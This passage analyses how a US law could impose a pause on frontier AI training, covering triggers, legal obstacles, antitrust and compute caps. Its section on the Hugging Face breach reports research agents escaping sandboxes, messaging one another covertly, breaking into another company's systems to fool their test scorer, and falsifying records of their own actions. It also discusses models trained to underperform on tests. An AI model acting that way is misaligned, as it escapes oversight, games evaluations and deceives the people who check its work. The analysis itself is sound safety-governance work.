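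Congress would also have to address the delays in ordinary rulemaking. Comment periods commonly last a month or two, and a major federal rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after it is published. Agencies can skip these steps for "good cause", but judges read that exception narrowly. A 90-day pause would be useless if it took four months to start. The statute could exempt the first order from these requirements and require public comment before any extension, as Washington State lets its cities act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

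Presidents have wide emergency powers, but none fits a domestic training halt very well. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's permission. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, but it covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so an American company training a model on its own chips would mostly fall outside it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, so the justices are unlikely to find that it authorises a pause on AI research.

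The Defense Production Act comes somewhat closer to authorizing a pause. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But stopping a run would take much more power than requiring a report, and the act is mainly for getting things produced.

### Free speech, vague wording and delegation

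A company might argue that training a model is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Around 2000, several federal appeals courts accepted that computer code can be speech, since programmers use it to communicate ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of those courts upheld an order forbidding a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. When a law restricts speech only incidentally, the government has to show an important interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

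A halt on training runs above a compute threshold would probably pass that test, because researchers could still write and publish whatever they liked. A ban on publishing papers about better training methods would be at serious risk of failing, because it would restrict speech based on its content. Two designs fall in between. A pause on all capabilities R&D could bar a researcher from describing an idea to a colleague. A ban on releasing model weights would stop a publication, although a judge might treat the weights more like the DVD program than a paper.

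A court could also strike down a pause law for vagueness, and the terms people naturally use to discuss AI safety are vague. Due process requires a law to tell people what it forbids, and judges apply this rule most strictly when the penalty is prison. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A law that made it a crime to train a model posing "a serious potential risk of catastrophe" would have almost the same wording and the same flaw.

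Judges tolerate more vagueness in business regulations that carry civil penalties, particularly if the law punishes only people who knew they were breaking it. A drafter should therefore start with civil fines and keep criminal penalties for people who knowingly defy a specific order. The order should state a number, such as an amount of computation or a score on a named test. The number may go out of date, but an engineer can tell whether a training run exceeds it.

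In theory Congress cannot hand over its lawmaking power, so a law letting an agency order a pause must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court last struck down federal laws for breaking this rule in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a multibillion-dollar telecoms subsidy programme. It has accepted instructions as broad as setting air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A statute that named the danger, the pause's maximum length and the facts the agency must find would be much more specific than that.

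Delegating to private groups is riskier. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding rules for others. An outside evaluator could test the models for an AI pause, but a government official should make the final decision. Congress also cannot let one chamber end or extend the pause on its own, because the Court held in 1983 that congressional action with legal effect has to pass both chambers and go to the president.

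### State pauses and federal preemption

Unlike Congress, a state does not need a specific grant of power in the Constitution, but its laws give way to federal law, a rule called preemption. In 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed it as a proposal in July, and Congress does not appear to have passed such a law since. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

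As of December 2026, no general federal ban seems to prevent a state pause. A company could still argue that the state was interfering with interstate commerce or foreign policy. On commerce, the state could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. California might similarly try to ban the sale of models trained in breach of a pause. That would reach companies that had moved their training to Texas, but it wouldn't affect models that companies used only internally.

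California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to halt training.

If Congress passed a pause, it would have to decide whether states could impose stricter or longer ones. Without a clause on this, a state might keep its own pause in force after the federal one ended, and the companies would be back in court.

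### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals who agree to hold back better products can leave customers paying for worse ones. Anyone harmed can sue for three times the loss, and the government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful and said the engineers should take that argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to stop training would be making a similar argument, that racing leads to dangerous models.

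This explains Amodei's remark in September that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. By 21 September, plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies' leaders had all publicly backed a slower pace, but that is not an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual deal.

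The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still asking its contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needs special protection.

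Much of this disagreement goes away if we consider each activity separately. Companies can probably share safety research or develop a common test for dangerous abilities, because judges weigh the benefits of such projects against any harm to competition. They can also lobby together for a law, because the Constitution protects joint lobbying. Each company can also slow down on its own. But a voluntary pause needs companies to promise each other not to train above a certain level before a certain date, and that agreement is the most likely to be illegal.

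Informal encouragement from officials would not protect that promise from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices. A section of the Defense Production Act does give companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements made under government supervision to meet a threat to national defence. Federal officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to stop production would be new, and the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose.

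A mandatory pause avoids the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute have not agreed to anything with each other. If Congress preferred a voluntary pause, it could pass an exemption that covers only the pause, requires government approval of the terms, and has an expiry date. The broad exemption that the companies wanted would be harder to defend, because it might protect deals that have little to do with safety.

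### What the White House Accord lets the government stop

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Amodei wrote in November that the Accord also advocated something like Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders given employee-like access to check a company's safety work.

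Officials cannot use the Accord to halt a training run or block a release, because it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as morally binding and says it leaves legislation open for later.

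If a company publicly promised audits and then skipped them, the Federal Trade Commission might file a complaint against it for deceiving customers, but that would penalize the company for the broken promise without shutting down the model. A voluntary accord also can't suspend the Sherman Act, so the signatories got no antitrust protection for an agreed slowdown.

The government's other arrangements mostly give it access to the models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions to evaluate before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration had not published it when a coalition of advocates complained in a letter of 9 September posted by ARI (2026).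 These reviews could be very useful for a pause, because they might produce the evidence that Salazar lacked. They would be less useful if the results stayed secret, since a judge reviewing a pause would want to see them.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the Accord binding. Even if it did, a law requiring audits and internal controls would need a separate clause on what happens when an auditor finds something alarming.

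### What the EU can withdraw from sale

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The American government lacks this power. The Commission can make such a request where "necessary and appropriate", for instance after its own evaluation raises serious concerns about large-scale harm. It can first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead.

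The law uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is up to €1.5 billion. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the act's duties.

The Commission's power under Article 93 does not cover training itself, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development carried out before a company puts a model on the market. Providers of the most powerful models must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and they may learn this before training ends. The Commission could therefore know about a training run in progress but be unable to use this power to stop it.

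Internal use is the larger gap. A company could train a model in the United States, never sell it in Europe, and use it to build a more capable successor. The Commission could keep the successor off the European market, and the prospect of losing that market might make the company more careful. But by the time the Commission blocked the successor, the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei would already have happened.

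## What should set off an AI pause?

The drafter of a condition-triggered pause has to choose the trigger, and there are five main candidates.

| Trigger | Who measures it | How late it fires | How a company could game it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer, checked against chip records | Before or during training | Use hidden chips, or get the same ability from less compute | Harmless large runs stop | A dangerous model that was cheap to train goes ahead |
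| Measured capability | Developer or outside evaluator | After much of the training | Train the model to score low, or submit a weaker version | Work on similar models stops for weeks | The developer keeps improving and using the model |
| Serious incident | Developer's monitors, victims, whistleblowers | After something has gone wrong | Don't look, or don't report | A few days' delay, and companies report less next time | The next incident may be much worse |
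| Speed of progress | Developers or research groups | Months after progress speeds up | Delay or withhold results | The whole industry stops over a blip | Safety work falls further behind |
| Estimated risk | Company, evaluator or expert panel | At any time, if the panel is right | Pick favourable experts or assumptions | The whole industry stops over a guess | A foreseeable disaster happens |

### Training compute

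Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will use, so a compute trigger can fire earlier than the others. It is also the easiest to write into law. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law uses the same number to define a frontier model.

A pause triggered only by training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed much of the frontier in 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the total includes the later stages of training and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another commenter replied that "most" leaves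 room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, though the trigger would still have missed some very capable ones.

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. If research continued at the same speed during a 90-day pause, the threshold would have to fall by about a third to cover the same capabilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by 16 to 60 times a year for developers catching up to a capability that others already have. At 60 times, the threshold would have to fall by nearly two-thirds in those 90 days.

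Companies could also train on chips that inspectors don't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing proposal requires auditors to verify how many chips a company has and what it does with them.

A compute threshold is probably more useful for deciding which models have to take safety tests than for starting a pause. A low threshold would include many harmless models, but they would only have to take an unnecessary test.

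### Measured capability

A capability trigger starts a pause when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as find unknown software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a 2026 bill, would go further and outlaw models with certain "precursor" traits. Capability is much closer than compute to what people worry about, but a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then the developer may already be using it internally.

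AI models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Anthropic reported in June that METR had rated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours "at least", near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a law had set a trigger at 40 hours, nobody could have confirmed that a model had reached it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

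In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that companies compare models by pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

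A trigger based on a model's loss is harder to get around than a compute threshold, because loss falls when developers find better methods as well as when they use more compute. But loss doesn't reflect what the later stages of training add. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so a loss trigger would have missed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between.

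Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that they split text into different units, and that Anthropic's loss looks lower because it uses more units per word. A regulator could reduce this problem by measuring loss per character on the same secret text. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks when used as a limit.

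### Speed of progress and estimated risk

A speed trigger fires when AI starts improving faster. It suits the worry that AI will help build its successors faster than people can check them, but it is likely to fire months late. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI published the data in November, nine months after the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, using data that includes a model released 19 months later.

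At the new rate of about 0.156 a year, OpenAI's models would cross the whole range that worries Pachocki, from 0.70 to 0.68, in about seven weeks. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, crossing it would have taken about 11 months. A regulator who checked the numbers every quarter could easily miss the whole change.

Acting on less data would cause false alarms. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives several innocent explanations for an apparent jump in Anthropic's progress. The company might have caught up with its rivals, or used an unusually large amount of compute for one model, which it could not keep doing.

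The companies would see a change sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A jump like that would be a good early warning, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so a regulator would want outsiders to check them.

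An estimated-risk trigger fires when experts think the chance of a disaster is too high, say 5% in the next year. It can use every kind of evidence and fire before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a 90-day pause would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of an AI attack that would do $300 billion of damage. (Both dollar figures are invented, although Amodei thinks a swarm of AI agents that took over the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.) The pause is worth its cost if the chance of the attack is above about 7%. If the attack would do $3 trillion of damage, the break-even chance falls to about 0.7%.

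Nobody can reliably tell a 0.7% chance from a 7% chance of something that has never happened. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, but called the number "very approximate vibes" that would change from day to day (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). If a pause depended on experts' risk estimates, whoever chose the experts would largely decide whether it happened.

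### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a capability trigger came out in September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one company's model turns out to be dangerous, every frontier developer should stop similar work. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
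3. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer. A third party should probably oversee this.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the test it failed.

The scheme comes in four versions.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
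|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Companies can ignore it |
| Agreement between developers | Auditor | The other developers, through contract penalties | Developers together | Antitrust law, and a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Shared auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power |
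| Required by law | Auditor | Regulator | Regulator | Slow to pass, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to the voluntary one. They think the shared auditor is close to the best mix of desirable and achievable, and that governments should eventually make pausing a legal duty. A shared auditor might also ease the antitrust problem, because it could warn each company separately without the companies talking to each other. But the companies would still have agreed to stop when the auditor told them to, so this might not satisfy a judge.

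A company that wanted to avoid a pause could train its model to pass the tests, so the scheme calls for secret test questions and a check that the company releases the same model the auditor tested. OpenAI's GPT-4 had changed between its outside testing and its release. A company in the lead might instead fake a test failure so that a pause holds back its competitors, and one that was behind might trigger a pause to catch up.

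Alaga and Schuett admitted that they had not settled how dangerous a model has to be to fail an evaluation, or how similar another company's model has to be before that company must stop too. Both questions are still hard, and a law could not work without answers to them.

### What the companies promised

Since 2023, AI companies have mostly made voluntary commitments, writing conditions for stopping into their own safety policies. In an August 2026 letter that Mowshowitz reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted these promises to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its own critical threshold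 until it had strong safeguards.

Two of these promises were weaker than they appear in the letter. Anthropic had promised to stop regardless of what its competitors did, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. A company that makes exceptions for its competitors' behaviour may never have to stop, because there will usually be a less careful competitor.

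The promises have had some effect, however. In August, OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model had reached the critical threshold and locked it down, according to Mowshowitz. It did not want a long pause, and it has since released Astra. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's abilities. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)).

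### Testing the triggers on the Hugging Face breach

In May 2026, about two months before the breach, OpenAI was training research models in environments that were supposed to be sealed. Some of the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) started leaving messages for one another through a shared software service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around then.

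On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The agents found another way out the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. After an alert about suspicious activity on its own network, OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

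METR checked only part of this. The dates OpenAI let the investigators examine left out the events in May, and their remit did not include OpenAI's response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, although the company had little reason to invent mistakes of its own.

A compute trigger would probably have been useless. The model mainly responsible was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers, so a threshold that allowed Sol would presumably have allowed that model too.

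A capability trigger would have had trouble because the agents escaped during a capability test, before anyone had the final results. The test was also designed to measure agents working alone, and METR found that together the agents did things none of them could have done individually.

A speed trigger could have fired only if OpenAI had shared its loss data months earlier than it did. It is harder to say what a panel estimating risk would have done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of other cases of AI agents misbehaving at the major companies. Those cases might have worried outside experts. But OpenAI's own staff apparently thought the danger was manageable, since OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards.

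An incident trigger would have done best, but only with the right threshold. If it required harm to another company, it would have fired on about 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face. If it covered any agent that reached the internet without permission, it could have fired in May, but there were dozens of known incidents across the industry, so pauses might have become almost constant. A trigger for unauthorised administrator access would have fired on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

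OpenAI has since adopted a small pause trigger. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the test carried on because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

### Should a pause wait for proof of danger?

The breach can support either side of this argument. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Someone who wants to wait for proof could say that warnings should work this way, with a small incident exposing a problem and the company fixing it. Pausing before anything has happened has a definite downside, and people may ignore later warnings if the first one looks like a false alarm.

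The other side doubts that the next warning will be as mild. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The next warning may be harder to notice. METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. More capable agents might falsify records well enough to hide an attack, in which case an incident trigger would not fire.

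The researcher Geoffrey Irving went further and argued that it was already irrational for anyone at a frontier company to do capabilities research. In August, Mowshowitz disagreed, but was much less sure of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

An early trigger is also legally weaker, because the immediate-threat test that Imperial County's data center freeze failed would be hard to meet with a forecast. Congress could set a lower standard for AI, but it would still need to explain why weak evidence justified stopping a whole industry.

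It is probably best to match the response to the evidence. After a sudden fall in training loss or a jump in AI-led research, a company could be required to run more tests and let outsiders examine its models. A serious incident could stop work on the model involved. An industry-wide pause would require evidence that other companies' models had the same problem. This approach would be less disruptive than pausing everyone at the first bad sign, and safer than waiting for a disaster.

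### A worked trigger clause

A clause built around unauthorised access might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The clause applies to every model whose training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must report to the Secretary of Commerce within 24 hours of finding evidence that the model has, without a person's permission, gained administrator-level access to a computer system or entered another organisation's private systems.
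2. The developer must stop training and running the model as soon as it finds the evidence, except to investigate in a sealed environment.
3. The Secretary has 72 hours from the report to decide whether the access took place and whether the model could do it again. An outside evaluator must read the relevant logs first. If the answer to both is yes, the Secretary orders a pause on that model, and any built from it, for up to 90 days. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the developer may resume after ten days.
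4. Within 21 days of the order, the evaluator tests comparable models at other companies. The Secretary may extend the pause only to models that show the same behaviour.
5. A company can appeal to a federal appeals court within 10 days of an order, and the court must rule within 30 days. The pause stays in force in the meantime unless the court finds that the Secretary had no substantial evidence.

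Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to stop the model on 5 July and report by 6 July, so the tests could not have restarted on 7 July. The Secretary would have had to decide by 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the law had given the Secretary a week to decide and let the tests continue in the meantime, the decision could have come on the last day of the attack.

The Secretary might still have made the wrong decision. OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had repaired the flaws it knew about. Its own security leaders did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. An evaluator who read the logs would have had a better chance of noticing this. Three days is not long for such a review, since METR's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six.

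The fourth part addresses the objection that defeated the first offshore drilling halt, which was that one company's accident does not prove all the others are dangerous. It also limits the harm from a false alarm, which would usually delay one company's model by a few days rather than stop the whole industry.

The clause's biggest weakness is that it relies on the company to notice the incident. OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A developer that doesn't monitor its models can miss incidents it should report, so the law would also have to require monitoring during internal tests. It would also have to fine companies that hide incidents and let victims and employees report them directly.

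## What should an AI pause stop, and how much time would it gain?

Once a trigger fires, the government has to tell companies exactly what to stop. Towns have it easy here, because a clerk who stops issuing permits has stopped nearly all new building. An AI company improves its models in several ways at once: it trains them, runs small experiments, generates data and, increasingly, has existing models do the research. A rule against one of these activities leaves the rest going. The main options, from most to least severe, are:

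| Option | What stops | What carries on | What auditors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt to capabilities R&D | All training and experiments | Serving customers with existing models | That every chip is serving customers or idle |
| Compute cap | Most capabilities R&D | A small research programme, safety work, serving customers | What each chip was used for, hour by hour |
| Ban on using recent models for AI research | Research help from models less than, say, nine months old | Training at full scale, and research by people and older models | Which model did which work |
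| Waiting period | The same help, but only for some days or weeks after training | Everything else | When each model was finished, and what it did next |
| Delay to one training run | That run | All research and all other training | That the run has not started |

### A full halt

The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a full halt by letting companies use their chips only to run finished models for outside customers. Any chips left over would sit idle. Inspectors would not have to work out what an experiment was for, since no company could run one.

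Some progress would continue during a pause. A company could generate training data and save it for later, and its engineers would keep looking for cheaper ways to serve customers. A technique that halves the cost of answering a customer may also halve the cost of running AI systems that do research after the pause.

A more serious drawback is that the halt would stop any safety research that needs chips. An interim moratorium is meant to allow time to finish a study, and this one would take away the equipment for it. The AI Futures Project would like to leave room for safety research, but doubts that a regulator could quickly learn to tell it apart from capabilities research. It therefore treats the full halt as a stopgap until a more selective rule is ready, which seems right. Such a halt might be sensible for a few weeks after an incident, but over a year it would waste most of the time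 it gained.

### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capabilities R&D. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal would do this indirectly, by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities R&D.

The safety research would have to be "transparent", meaning that companies publish the results and nearly all the code. This would reduce the need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so regulators and companies could easily disagree about how to classify it. A company that has to publish the work gains little by passing off capabilities research as safety research, because it would pay the whole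 cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But it might also keep its best methods out of those experiments to avoid revealing them, and the safety results would then be less informative about its real models. The proposal would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once officials had worked out which code companies could keep secret.

A company could also abuse permission to serve customers by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model and counting the work as customer service. The August proposal would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

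In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed directly capping capabilities R&D at 15% of a company's compute, starting in January 2027. The rest would go to uses such as serving customers and safety work. In their example of a company with no cap, capabilities R&D takes 64% of the compute and customers get 19%, so the cap would cut that company's capabilities R&D compute by about three-quarters.

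The definition of capabilities R&D includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Developers therefore couldn't exempt an experiment by saying it was for safety, but some safety teams would have to compete with product teams for the same 15%.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A cap is only useful if outsiders can check it. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish verified compute disclosures, which are regular reports on how they use their chips. Their website for the proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), sets out four steps:

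1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model and data it used.
2. Staff and AI models sort the jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else, and convert hours on different chips into a common unit.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It adds an estimate of the error and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities R&D.
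4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Companies would first publish the figures in the safety plans that California's frontier AI law requires, and later in documents where false statements carry real liability, such as financial reports. Executives who could be punished for a wrong number would have a strong reason to check it themselves.

Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that mislabel capabilities R&D or do it on somebody else's chips. They accept that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logging, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. That cap could still work, but the August proposal allows only 5% for capabilities R&D, so the same error could let a company use 11%, more than double its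 limit.

The milder options need nearly as much checking. Lifland points out that to enforce a ban on using recent models for research, auditors have to confirm that no job inside the company uses a banned model, that nobody outside is doing the research with that model and passing back the results, and that the company is not using a competitor's newer model. A company with hidden chips could use them to break any of these rules.

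### Keeping new models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project's other main proposal in August was to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train new models as fast as they liked and sell them immediately. Customers would get each model months before the company's researchers did, so the public would have time to find its faults before it helped build a successor. An untrustworthy model would also have to wait nine months for a chance to sabotage the company's research.

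Such a lag slows progress little at first and more later, when each new model is much better at research than the last and extra time is probably worth most, whereas a fixed cap gains most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), from the same group, rate caps as about equal to lags or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both a cap for an immediate slowdown and a lag for a lasting one.

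Amodei's November essay proposes a legal waiting period for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use such a model to improve future ones, and an expert agency could extend the period substantially.

This wording has two gaps. A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them significant. It could also argue about which day a model was finished, since developers save many versions during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fix for both. Under the proposal, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact settings, and the wait starts that day. If anyone changes the model afterwards, the code no longer matches. A model is covered if it is substantially more capable than the last one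 that completed its wait, so a series of small improvements eventually triggers a new wait. The developer first judges for itself whether a model is covered, and faces a penalty if it was wrong.

Under this plan the wait would start at 10 days. It might rise to 90, because some problems, such as the behaviour of large groups of agents, take longer to appear. Staff could use the model for safety tests during the wait. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named version early, for instance if that version fixed a flaw in a model that was already causing harm. This exception would be hard to abuse because it is narrow.

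### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted weak versions of the two mildest options. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

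The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it has moved more than 100 technical employees off frontier development teams. Amodei says the delay will continue if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). So the delay includes required work, a minimum length and a sort of exit condition, although Anthropic alone decides whether it has met that condition.

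Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and was going to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. A verified compute disclosure would be much better evidence, because it would show what the chips reserved for pretraining were used for in December.

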